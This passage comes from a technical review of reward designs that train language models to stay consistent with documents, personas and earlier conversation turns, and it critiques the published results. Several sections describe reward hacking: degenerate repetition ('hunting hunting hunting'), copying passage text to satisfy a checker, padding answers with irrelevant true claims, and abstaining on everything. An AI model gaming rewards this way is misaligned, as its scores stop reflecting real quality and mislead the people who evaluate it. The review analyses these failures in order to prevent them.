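The researchers tested the models on 11 datasets, eight with short answers and three with long ones. They calculated two averages, one counting a short answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected answer, and the other if it contained the expected answer. Both averages include the same scores for the long answers, which come from a separate checker that looks for unsupported statements.

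| Model | Average with exact matches | Average with contained answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| Supervised training on the same questions | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Context-DPO | 54.0 | 59.8 |
| CANOE | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 65.3 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 22.6 points in exact matches, but some of that comes from the model learning to answer briefly, because "He comes from Japan" isn't an exact match for "Japan". On FiQA, a dataset of true passages, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while answers that contained the right words rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%. FiQA alone contributed 8.9 of the 22.6 points. The average gain in answers that contained the right words was 16.2 points, which is a better estimate of the improvement.

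Even that may not be due entirely to the reward. In the tests, CANOE's models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the prompts for short questions told the other models to answer in a few words. An untrained model with CANOE's prompt would have been a useful comparison.

The long-answer results are more convincing evidence that the training transferred, because CANOE's training included neither summarization nor text simplification and its reward did not use the checker. The share of replies without unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for summaries and from 77.1% to 84.4% for simplified texts. The gain on short answers does not come mainly from learning to accept false passages. When the researchers replaced the counterfactual questions with factual ones, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, still far above the untrained model's 51.9%.

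### Context-DPO

The Context-DPO row in the table refers to an earlier method from *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which also uses false passages but trains on pairs of replies. In one example, the passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as a citizen of the United States and Željko Komšić as its president. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The reasoning in the preferred reply leads to Komšić, while in the rejected reply, which the researchers call "stubborn", it leads to Charles III.

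Every rejected reply therefore contradicts the context. This teaches consistency more directly than the persona training by Li, Liu and colleagues, in which the rejected replies were often generic rather than contradictory.

Bi and colleagues measured how often each model gave the passage's answer:

| Model | One fact: before | One fact: after | Several facts, one false: before | Several facts, one false: after |
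| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 45.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 30.6% | 54.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 61.2% |

Supervised training on the preferred replies alone raised Llama 3's score on single facts by only about one point, to 36.9%. The larger gain seems to have come from also training on the rejected replies.

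In the comparison by Si and colleagues, Context-DPO still did well on this kind of question, with 72.9% accuracy against CANOE's 80.9%. But on FaithEval's multiple-choice questions it scored 37.5%, well below the untrained model's 52.0%, while CANOE scored 74.6%. The two methods differ in their data as well as their algorithms, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is better than DPO. CANOE's more varied contexts may explain much of the difference.

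Neither method trains on conversations. In CANOE, the model answers a single question about a passage, so it never has to combine facts from several turns or stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Si and colleagues suggest multi-turn questions as future work.

### Quoting earlier turns before answering

Pang and colleagues apply a similar reward to facts that are spread across a conversation. Their method, Self-Recall Thinking, trains a model to copy the earlier turns it needs, word for word, into its reasoning before it answers. When the customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking, the model first quotes the customer's membership tier from turn 1, the $180 price from turn 5 and the branch from turn 6. (The quotation printed in the paper leaves out the rule that the discount starts at $150, which the model would also need.)

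The reward is the sum of a format score, a recall score and an answer score. The recall score compares the turns the model quoted with the turns it should have quoted:

recall reward = 2.5 × (turns in both sets / turns in either set) − 1.25

Suppose the right turns are {1, 5, 6} and the model quotes {5, 6, 9}. Two turns are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the reward is 2.5 × 2/4 − 1.25 = 0. Other choices would score as follows:

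| Turns quoted | In both sets | In either set | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 1, 5, 6, 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 5, 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 5, 6, 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All of turns 1 to 20 | 3 | 20 | −0.88 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | −1.25 |

The model scores badly if it quotes the whole conversation, so it has to be selective. Leaving out a needed turn lowers the score slightly more than adding a useless one. This is sensible because a missing price is more likely to ruin the answer than an irrelevant remark.

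The answer score is weaker because it is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's answer and the reference answer. "The discount applies" and "the discount doesn't apply" probably have similar embeddings, so an answer that contradicts the conversation could score nearly as high as the correct one.

The training data came from existing dialogues of 8 to 32 turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the smallest set of earlier turns needed for each answer and wrote the reasoning. To select dialogues that depend on distant turns, the researchers required at least one earlier turn that satisfied

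0.6 × similarity to the question + 0.4 × e^(−0.15 × distance in turns) > 0.6

This formula favors recent turns. A turn just before the question needs a similarity above 0.43, one ten turns back needs 0.85, and one twenty turns back needs 0.97. An early remark about cat hair would fall below the threshold when the user later asked about flowers, although models most often miss such indirect connections.

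Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these examples, first by imitation and then with GRPO. They compared it with six other methods for handling long contexts or hidden reasoning, using F1, which for question answering usually measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference:

| Test | F1 | Best other method | Seconds per answer | Fastest other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
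| SRQA (long dialogues) | 78.4 | 75.0 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 84.0 | 83.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| SimpleQA (standalone factual questions) | 56.1 | 53.6 | 8.7 | 10.2 |

The abstract reports a 4.7% relative improvement in F1 and a 14.7% relative reduction in delay on SimpleQA, each against a different competitor. SimpleQA's questions don't depend on an earlier conversation, so it is unclear why learning to recall earlier turns would help. The 3.4-point gain on SRQA is more relevant, although the researchers built that test with the same filter.

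A separate experiment removed parts of the method. The full version recalled 92.5% of the needed turns and answered 78.9% of the questions correctly. Without reinforcement learning, the figures were 85.3% and 74.1%. The weakest variant, which apparently relied on prompting alone, reached 81.0% and 72.2%. If it did use only prompting, reinforcement learning improved both figures more than the imitation stage did.

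In 8-turn dialogues, 56.1% of the errors occurred even though the model had recalled the right turns. In 32-turn dialogues, this share fell to 38.8%, while missing turns rose from 23.5% to 35.9% of errors. Zhu and Yuan also found that a model can repeat a fact and still fail to use it correctly.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

Many errors in long conversations begin when a model answers too soon. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, give the example of a user who asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes, then reveals the details over several messages. An ordinary model immediately assumes ten plants and answers "10". By the end, the user has said that Steve eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and that each vine produces three a week. The couple eat 63 tomatoes a week and so need 21 vines,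 but the model answers "10" again.

The RLAAR method uses two rewards. If the user has revealed everything, the model gets 1 for a correct final answer. A tenth of the multi-turn conversations stop before the user has revealed everything, and in these the model gets 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Until the last message, the trained model said that it couldn't answer the tomato question, and then it gave the right answer.

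Long conversations are hard to learn from at first, because the model rarely gets the final answer right. The researchers therefore started with complete problems in a single message, then split them into two messages. Each time the average reward reached 80% of its single-message level, they added another message, up to five. When the problem came in pieces, a small model kept 71.9% of its single-message accuracy with this curriculum and 63.2% without it.

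For the larger Qwen3-8B, this ratio rose from 62.6% to 75.1% on average over four kinds of task. Accuracy in conversation also rose, from an average of 50.6% to 60.6%, so the higher ratio was not due only to lower single-message accuracy. The model declined to answer 73.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.5%. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies left the ratio almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

The abstention reward needs careful dosing, as tests on Qwen3-1.7B showed:

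| Share of unanswerable conversations in training | Single-message accuracy kept | Unanswerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Comparing average rewards helps explain the collapse. If a share m of the conversations is unanswerable, a model that always abstains gets an average reward of m, while one that always answers, and is right on answerable conversations with probability a, gets (1 − m) × a. Before training, the small model solved 44.4% of the mathematics problems in conversation. At that accuracy, always abstaining gets a higher reward than always answering once m exceeds 31%. Abstaining only on unanswerable conversations would get a higher reward still, but saying "Abstain" every time is much easier to learn.

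### Using the single-message answer as an anchor

Waiting doesn't help when the user corrects a mistake, because the model has already answered. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers this case. In one of its examples, a user asks what John's physical therapy cost. He went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. Before the user gives a price, the model invents insurance that covers 80% of the cost. When the user adds that an hour costs $125, the model calculates $3,000, deducts the invented coverage and answers $600.

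The researchers call this tendency to stick to earlier reasoning "contextual inertia". GPT-4o traced more than 70% of the failures they examined to the model's earlier replies, though this may be an overestimate. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues erased one earlier reply at a time from failed conversations. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, at least one of these deletions reversed the failure in 48.4% of the conversations.

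The training method of Chen and colleagues, RLSTA, uses the fact that the same model often succeeds when it gets all the information at once. The program merges the user's messages into one prompt and calculates how likely the original model would be to give the new reply to that prompt. If p₁ to p_M are the probabilities of the reply's tokens, then

anchor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

reward = correctness + anchor / 8

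Correctness is 0 or 1, and each GRPO group has 8 replies. The merged prompt doesn't mention insurance, so words about insurance get low probabilities. In a hypothetical example, four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an anchor of 0.9. If one token's probability drops to 0.1, the anchor drops to 0.52.

The anchor is too small to outweigh correctness, but it still ranks the replies when all eight are wrong. With correctness alone, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing. With the anchor, training favors replies that rely on the user's information. However, this also makes some wrong replies more likely, as in the groups of out-of-character replies that CRPO tries to correct.

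The researchers trained each model on at most 600 conversations about school mathematics, keeping only those where the model did better with the merged prompt than in conversation. Each score below is the average of three tests: mathematics with information added in pieces, programming with information added in pieces, and mathematics with corrections.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, correctness only | RLSTA |
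| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Rewarding correct answers produced most of the gain, and the anchor added between 0.017 and 0.053. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the anchor lowered the score on corrections from 0.836 to 0.822, although RLSTA still scored far above the untrained model's 0.669.

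RLSTA also made the models more selective in using their previous replies. Their final answers still resembled those replies when they had been useful, but less so when they had been misleading. This is better than discarding all earlier replies, which can also make a model fail where it would have succeeded.

On the tasks that RLAAR used, Qwen2.5-7B kept 74.4% of its single-message performance with RLSTA and 76.4% with RLAAR. RLSTA did better at mathematics and issuing commands to software, while RLAAR did better at database queries and at programming, which was part of its training. Adding an instruction to abstain raised RLSTA's figure to 77.3%, so the two approaches seem compatible.

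### What these rewards miss in open-ended chat

Some messages in ordinary chat, such as "Hi, want to be friends?", have no correct answer for a program to check. A program can check whether the car salesman says he is 40 when someone asks his age, but in ordinary chat he may mention it at any time, or never. The reward also covers only the facts that someone thought to ask about. If a model gives the right price for a booking but the wrong branch, a question about the price won't reveal the error.

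A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against the context, includes an experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Rewarding only correct final answers improved the answers but lowered the model's score for faithful reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each step improved both. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical questions, rewards a correct answer only if the evidence the model cites supports its claims. Both approaches to the reward again depend on a detector to decide whether a text supports a claim, so they are subject to its errors.

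RLSTA may be the easiest of these methods to adapt to chat, because it also worked with the anchor as the only reward. This version performed about as well as the full one, although the researchers still used correct answers to select the training conversations. Without that selection, it scored lower than before but comparably to ordinary GRPO, which did use correct answers.

But the anchor would be unsuitable for a simulated patient, because the merged prompt contains only the user's messages and not the patient's replies. If the patient mentioned a sister in the third reply and denies having one in the ninth, the anchor doesn't penalize the contradiction. It could even reward the denial, which may be a likely reply to the user's messages alone. Ignoring its earlier replies helps a model that has invented an insurance policy, but a simulated patient has to stay consistent with the details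 it has invented.

In many real conversations, only the user knows the correct answer, as with the traveller who rejects a proposed flight. Morosini and colleagues handle this during the conversation instead of through training. Their method, Loci, estimates the probability that each of the assistant's earlier interpretations ruled out what the user wants. It discards an interpretation that is very probably wrong and asks the user about a doubtful one, which supplies the missing information but adds a few questions. After a first wrong proposal, Loci needed on average 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges to reach the right one than the best alternative, depending on the subject.

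## What consistency rewards do to relevance, fluency and variety

Training a model only to be consistent can ruin its conversation. Mesgar and colleagues showed this by training their dialogue model with the consistency sub-reward alone, leaving out those for relevance, fluency and non-repetition. In one example, the persona's only fact was "i like hunting." The model replied "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting" both when someone greeted it and asked how it was doing and when asked about its hobbies.

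This reply earns a high reward because the classifier receives only the persona and the reply, so it can't detect that the reply ignores a greeting. It also has no label for nonsense, only entailment, contradiction and neutral, and a string of "hunting" is closer to entailing "i like hunting" than to contradicting it. The classifier's training data may add to the problem. An entailment label in Dialogue NLI can rest on a shared word such as "dog", so a classifier trained on those labels could easily learn to predict entailment from the word "hunting" alone.

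When the persona has only one fact, a confident entailment brings the consistency score close to its maximum of 1, so adding a verb or an answer can barely raise the score further.

With a four-fact persona, the model produced sentences but had a similar problem. It played a mechanic who fixes airplanes and prefers vinyl records. When asked about hobbies, it mentioned the records but went back to airplanes in the same reply. When the other person said "sounds cool", it said four times that it also fixes airplanes, or "them". Mesgar and colleagues call this behavior nagging and self-centered.

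### Repeating, copying and staying neutral

Mesgar and colleagues also trained a separate version on each of the other sub-rewards alone. The table compares these versions with the one trained on the full weighted reward. The classifier that supplied the consistency reward also produced the first three columns, which are percentages of fact–reply pairs. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the human's reply.

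| Sub-rewards used | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Repeated tokens | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 34.02% | 1.36% | 64.62% | 36.20% | 16.34 |
| Relevance | 12.24% | 1.42% | 86.34% | 13.36% | 16.12 |
| Fluency | 0.46% | 0.20% | 99.35% | 12.21% | 12.77 |
| Non-repetition | 3.53% | 0.57% | 95.90% | 1.62% | 17.91 |
| All four, weighted | 14.14% | 1.32% | 84.54% | 9.61% | 20.75 |

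Training on consistency alone produced more than twice as many entailments as training on the full reward, but no fewer contradictions. The entailment rate was 34%, and since each persona has four or five facts, the average reply entailed about one and a half of them. The replies said more about the persona but were less relevant and less fluent, and more than a third of the tokens repeated the one before.

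When its replies mentioned facts, they were right more often. Of the pairs that weren't neutral, 96% were entailments, compared with 91% under the full reward. This is unsurprising, because repeating a fact word for word is an easy way to get it right. But the replies mentioned facts so much more often that the number of contradictions stayed about the same.

The fluency sub-reward had the opposite effect. It favors sentences to which a language model assigns the highest probability, and these tend to be generic. The resulting model almost never contradicted its persona (0.20% of pairs) and would look like the best of the five on contradiction rate alone. However, its replies almost never mentioned the persona (0.46%) and were the least similar to what people wrote. Mesgar and colleagues point out that neutral replies are a trivial way to avoid contradictions.

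When the context includes a document, a model can also take the shortcut of copying from it. A copied sentence is unlikely to contradict its source, so a checker that looks for unsupported statements will accept it. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct short answers, it began copying fragments of the passage. Its accuracy on short questions rose from 51.9% to 66.6%, but GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5 out of 100. The researchers left the model's faithfulness score out of their results because copying had made it meaningless.

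### Adding rewards for quality

The rewards included nothing to preserve quality, so these failures don't show that consistency and quality conflict. A better test is to add a reward for quality and see whether consistency falls.

Song and colleagues tested this by using their consistency and naturalness rewards separately and together. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human replies better. A perplexity of 30 means that predicting each word is, on average, as hard as guessing among 30 equally likely words. They measured variety by distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences as a share of the text, multiplied here by 10,000. Similarity to the human reply, based on word embeddings, is a rough measure of relevance.

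| Rewards used | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Similarity to human reply | Entailment | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5 | 823 | 63.8 | 13.23% | 12.08% |
| Naturalness | 32.3 | 1,078 | 64.8 | 14.01% | 11.32% |
| Consistency (BERT) | 41.3 | 517 | 59.9 | 17.13% | 7.19% |
| Both | 29.9 | 1,275 | 66.9 | 19.07% | 5.56% |

The consistency reward alone cut contradictions by 40%, but it made the replies less fluent, less relevant and much less varied. Adding the naturalness reward made the replies better on all three measures than they were before reinforcement learning. It also reduced contradictions further, which would be unexpected if gains in consistency required losses in quality.

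It is less clear why the naturalness reward helped consistency. The NLI classifier was trained on sentences that people wrote, so it is probably more accurate on replies that resemble them. Without the naturalness reward, the model can drift towards odd sentences that the classifier wrongly scores highly. A different classifier, such as the one Song and colleagues used for evaluation, may not make the same error.

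With the consistency reward alone, about 24% of the replies entailed or contradicted a persona fact, compared with 25% before, so more talk about the persona didn't cause the loss of variety either. This differs from Mesgar and colleagues' result, perhaps because Song and colleagues' formula gives no extra reward for a second fact.

The fix Si and colleagues found for copying supports the same conclusion. Their full method, which adds the proxy reward for the long answer, achieved a quality rating of 79.7, well above the untrained model's, and raised accuracy on short questions from 66.6% to 73.1%. An additional reward based on the length of the long answer made no significant difference.

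The same thing happens when the reward is for truth about the world instead of consistency with a conversation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. A program called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and looks for evidence for each one on the web. If it finds F supported claims out of T, the main reward is

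precision reward = F / (T + 1)

An answer can earn this reward without being useful. In an early experiment, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

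To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward whenever an LLM judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. They also tried a small bonus for detail, equal to 0.01 × log(1 + F). For evaluation they used a stronger judge, GPT-4o, and measured how often it preferred the trained model's answers to the original's:

| Reward | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
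| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding the relevance reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the preference rate by 10.9 points. Almost all of the damage therefore came from leaving relevance out of the original reward. The evidence is limited because no people rated the answers, though using different judges for training and evaluation makes it less likely that the model merely learned to produce what one judge scores highly.

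Adding the detail bonus to the precision reward led the model to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, much as the persona model kept mentioning airplanes. These statements increased both the number and the share of supported claims, so the model's improvement on every factual measure was misleading.

The precision reward alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although one might expect such a reward to shorten answers, since a single safe claim is easier to get right than fifty. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason, because it gives a very short answer a low score even if every claim is correct. One correct claim scores only 1/2, while ten score 10/11 and fifty score 50/51.

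### How often a chatbot should mention its persona

Unlike these experiments, Shea and Yu's study had people talk to the trained models. Each of the 90 participants chatted for at least seven turns with one of three chatbots: the original BlenderBot 3, the version trained with GOLD or the version trained with VaRMI. Participants then read the chatbot's persona and rated, from 1 to 5, the conversation's quality and how well the chatbot had represented its persona. The margins below are 95% margins of error for the change from the original BlenderBot 3, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

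| Chatbot | Consistency | Change | Quality | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.67 | | 3.20 | |
| GOLD | 4.30 | +0.63 ± 0.57 | 2.77 | −0.43 ± 0.57 |
| VaRMI | 3.97 | +0.30 ± 0.61 | 3.33 | +0.13 ± 0.52 |

Of these changes, only GOLD's gain in consistency is statistically significant. With 30 people per chatbot, even a drop of 0.43 in quality could be due to chance, and VaRMI's gains are smaller than that.

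Shea and Yu report significant gains for VaRMI on both measures after a statistical correction for strict and lenient raters, but this result deserves some suspicion. Each person rated only one chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a strict rater or a bad conversation. The correction also shrank the reported standard deviations from around 1 to around 0.26, about what one would expect for the uncertainty in an average of 30 ratings. If the corrected figures represent that uncertainty, the significance test took the sample size into account twice, and VaRMI's gains remain unproven.

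The written comments are consistent with the drop in quality for GOLD. Several people complained that the chatbot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some felt the conversation was almost scripted. People complained about all three chatbots, mostly about awkward language and abrupt changes of subject, but the complaints about overdoing the persona were worst for GOLD. The original was the only chatbot that several people criticized for not representing its persona enough.

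The lack of a fluency reward explains this less easily than it explains "hunting hunting", because GOLD learned from fluent sentences that people wrote. But Shea and Yu had discarded the neutral replies, so every reply with a positive reward entailed a persona fact, and the model never received a reward for simply answering the other person's question. VaRMI used the same data with apparently better results, so the weighting matters too. GOLD gives more weight to words the model was already likely to produce, which may have led the model to repeat the same few remarks about itself.

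Song and colleagues found that about half of the human replies in PersonaChat were neutral towards the persona, which they consider natural because much of conversation consists of things like greetings and questions. Replies that do relate to the persona are probably less common in ordinary conversation, since PersonaChat's writers had instructions to get to know each other.

If 48% of human replies entail at least one persona fact, people mention at least 0.48 facts per reply, which gives a rough target. For the model that Mesgar and colleagues trained, multiplying the entailment rate by the four or five facts in each persona gives about 0.5 facts per reply before reinforcement learning, 0.6 to 0.7 with the full reward, and 1.4 to 1.7 with the consistency reward alone. The comparison is inexact because the two figures come from different classifiers and a reply can entail several facts.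 Still, it suggests that the supervised model already mentioned persona facts about as often as people do, and that rewarding entailment made it mention them more often than people do.

The consistency ratings for GOLD have the same bias as the classifier. Shea and Yu asked how well the chatbot represented its persona, so a chatbot that worked all five facts into seven turns could earn a perfect score. They acknowledge that fully representing a persona in such a short chat may be unnatural, and suggest that the best consistency score may be closer to VaRMI's than to the maximum.

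### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to fix an incomplete reward is to add weighted sub-rewards. This worked reasonably well for Mesgar and colleagues. On dialogues the model hadn't trained on, the full reward reduced the share of repeated tokens from 9% to 7% and raised F1 from 17.06 to 17.78, while perplexity got slightly worse, from 21.31 to 22.64. Human judges' plausibility ratings didn't fall.

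The search was too noisy to determine the weights reliably to two decimal places. Among the combinations that used only consistency and fluency, weights of 0.70 and 0.30 gave an F1 of 16.37, 0.65 and 0.35 gave 19.90, and 0.60 and 0.40 gave 16.98. Changing the weights by 0.05 is unlikely to raise F1 by about three points and then lower it again, so much of the difference is probably chance variation in training. Choosing the best of about 30 noisy runs also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. The supervised model had already trained on the dialogues used in the search, which may explain why the winning score of 20.75 was well above the 17.78 on new dialogues.

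Each sub-reward can also have gaps. The non-repetition sub-reward penalizes a token only if it matches the previous token. "Hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting" would score just 0.2 out of 1, but the reply about fixing airplanes would score 1, because no word in it appears twice in a row. The fluency sub-reward may not catch repeated phrases either, since they are easy for a language model to predict. In the ablation, training for fluency alone left 12.21% of tokens repeated, more than the full reward did.

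Mesgar and colleagues suggest that some of their model's contradictions got through because relevance and fluency made up for the consistency penalty. With a persona of five facts, those scores would have to be much higher to do so. In the invented example of the car salesman, giving the wrong age lowered the total reward by 0.14 compared with a neutral reply. Fluency has a weight of 0.22, so its score would have to be 0.64 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 to make up for this alone. Smaller advantages could together offset the penalty, but classifier errors, which Mesgar and colleagues also mention, seem a more likely explanation.

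In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to fixed weights for a different reason. They train role-playing models with separate GPT-4o scores for basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style. If three replies score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), equal weights give each a total of 2, so GRPO treats them identically, even though the third failed at basic dialogue. Rewarding the third reply doesn't help a model that most needs to improve its basic dialogue.

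Their method changes the weights during training. For each score, it fits a straight line to the recent averages and uses it to predict the current one. The score that exceeds its prediction by the most becomes the focus and gets the largest weight. The method then ignores replies that do well overall but badly on the focus. For example, suppose the focus is persona knowledge and three replies score as follows:

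| Reply | Persona knowledge | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A scores higher than B on both measures, so the two rankings agree. C has the highest total but the worst persona knowledge, so the method drops it from the update.

On PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark scored from 1 to 5, ordinary GRPO lowered the average score of a supervised model based on Qwen3-8B from 4.58 to 4.34, while the full method raised it to 4.75. The changing weights contributed little. A version without them that wrote out its thoughts before replying and learned from a stronger model's replies reached 4.70. The persona consistency score was 4.78 without the changing weights and 4.79 with them.

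The method may also be risky because it favors whichever score is rising unusually fast, and a score can rise fast when the model has found an easy way to inflate it. Liao and colleagues note that LLM judges may give higher scores for persona knowledge to longer replies that contain redundant facts. They try to counter this by including a stronger model's reply in each group. That reply gives the model a better example to learn from only if the judge scores it higher than the padded replies.

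### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the original model. The training objective that Mesgar and colleagues describe doesn't include one, which may be why their model collapsed so completely. The original model would almost never write "hunting" five times in a row, so a strong enough penalty should prevent such repetition.

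Milder problems can persist despite the penalty. Chen and colleagues used such a penalty, but their model still learned to pad its answers with irrelevant facts. Si and colleagues used one in their main training, and presumably also in the run where the model learned to copy. These replies are less bizarre than "hunting hunting", so a model doesn't have to change as much to produce them.

A penalty of this kind limits how far the model moves without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, give a formula that shows the consequence. They study models trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, and ask what happens to the style of the answers. In a simplified theoretical model, the probability of each style after training is proportional to

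old probability × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

where μ is how often the model gets the right answer in that style and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward never measures style, but it still favors styles in which the model is more often right.

As an invented example, suppose a model asked to play a kindergartener answers in a childlike style half the time and a plain style the other half, and gets 10% of problems right in the childlike style and 90% in the plain one. With a weak penalty (β = 0.5), training reduces the childlike style from 50% to 20% of answers and raises overall accuracy from 50% to 88%. A strong penalty (β = 5) preserves the persona by preventing most of the learning, so the childlike style falls only to 46% of answers and accuracy rises only to 55%.

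Experiments give this some support. On PersonaGym's persona consistency task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.19 before training and 3.06 after reinforcement learning on mathematics, despite a KL penalty. The drop is small, and supervised training on worked solutions to the same problems lowered the score more, to 2.53. In another comparison, an LLM judge found Llama 3.1 8B more like a kindergartener than the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of cases and less like one in 33.0%. Qwen's training included this type of reinforcement learning, but the models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

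Oh and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the prompts and keeping the same reward. They added a randomly chosen persona to each mathematics problem, so the model practised solving problems in many roles. Its persona consistency score, measured on personas that did not appear in training, rose to 3.41, above the original model's. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same (86.4%, compared with 86.1% without personas). This suggests that some losses come from a narrow set of training prompts, and that varied prompts can prevent them without a reward for the quality at risk.

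### When the trade-off is real

Avoiding contradictions seems to do little or no harm to the quality of replies. Of the four versions of the model that Song and colleagues tested, the one with the fewest contradictions also gave the most fluent and varied replies. There is no obvious reason for consistency and quality to conflict, since "i am 40" is as fluent and relevant as "i am 50". If a reward for avoiding contradictions does damage quality, the first causes to consider are a missing reward or a loophole in the detector.

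A reply has limited space, so talking about the persona leaves less room to respond to the other person. A sentence about airplanes, for example, takes the place of a question about their day. Up to a point this improves the conversation, as when a model rarely reveals anything about itself, but beyond that point each additional fact makes the reply less responsive. An extra sub-reward can help find the right balance, but it can't remove this conflict.

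Chen and colleagues found a similar limit for facts about the world. With the relevance reward in place, a small bonus for detail raised the number of supported claims per answer from 29.0 to 32.8, and GPT-4o still chose the trained model's answers 51.8% of the time. When they made the bonus ten times larger, supported claims rose to 44.2 per answer, but GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers only 45.7% of the time. Unsupported claims also rose, from 12.8 to 17.0 per answer.

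That rise points to another trade-off, between saying more and making fewer errors. A model that states persona facts correctly 91% of the time will make about 9 errors in 100 statements and about 18 in 200. It can avoid them all by saying nothing about itself, as the model trained only for fluency nearly did. Better accuracy eases this trade-off, because a model that is right 99% of the time can talk about itself nine times as much as the 91% model and make the same number of errors.

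A reward for consistency should therefore penalize contradictions wherever they occur, as long as the detector is accurate enough, but reward persona facts only where they help to answer the message. For example, it should reward a mention of airplanes in reply to "what do you do for a living?" but not in reply to "sounds cool". The classifiers in these experiments couldn't make that distinction because they never received the message. An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation could, though it would need instructions not to reward persona facts for their own sake.

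## When a reply should depart from what was said before

The consistency rewards described so far treat every earlier statement as binding. That works for a car salesman's age, but users change their minds, models make mistakes, documents contain errors, and people change. In these cases, a reward that only compares a reply with earlier text can penalize a correct reply or reward an incorrect one.

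### The user revises a request

Shil and Samui describe a user who is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and asks what audience it would attract. The assistant suggests young professionals who want an energetic start. The user then asks to change the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind" for a decaf line, and the assistant says it suits people who want a calm morning. Because the assistant has described the same brand in opposite ways, a detector could report a contradiction. Using that detector as a reward would push the model to keep using outdated information, as models already do with old prices.

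Shil and Samui's detector, SKG-Eval, therefore filters the history before comparing anything:

1. It looks for a sign of revision in the user's message, such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" or "instead".
2. If it finds one, it identifies the earlier claims that the user is revising, here the first slogan.
3. It leaves those claims out when it compares the new reply with the history.

Deleting the old claim keeps the contradiction check from flagging a reply that follows the user's revision. But if the assistant kept the old slogan, the check would miss the error, because the program compares a reply only with claims from earlier turns and has just deleted the relevant one. To catch this, a reward would need to replace the old claim with the new one.

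It is also unclear how long the exclusion lasts. In the main description it is temporary, so if the assistant mentioned the relaxing slogan again a few turns later, the program could report that it contradicts the energetic one. An appendix instead describes marking the old claim as "deprecated", which would prevent this if the mark is permanent.

Keywords are a crude way to recognize a revision. "Actually, let's have salmon" is a revision but contains none of the five keywords, and "Does skipping breakfast change my metabolism?" contains one without being a revision. Shil and Samui list misjudged revisions among the program's failures. They tested the filter on a single conversation written for the purpose, in which the main dish changes from tacos to salmon, and they give no accuracy figure for the filter.

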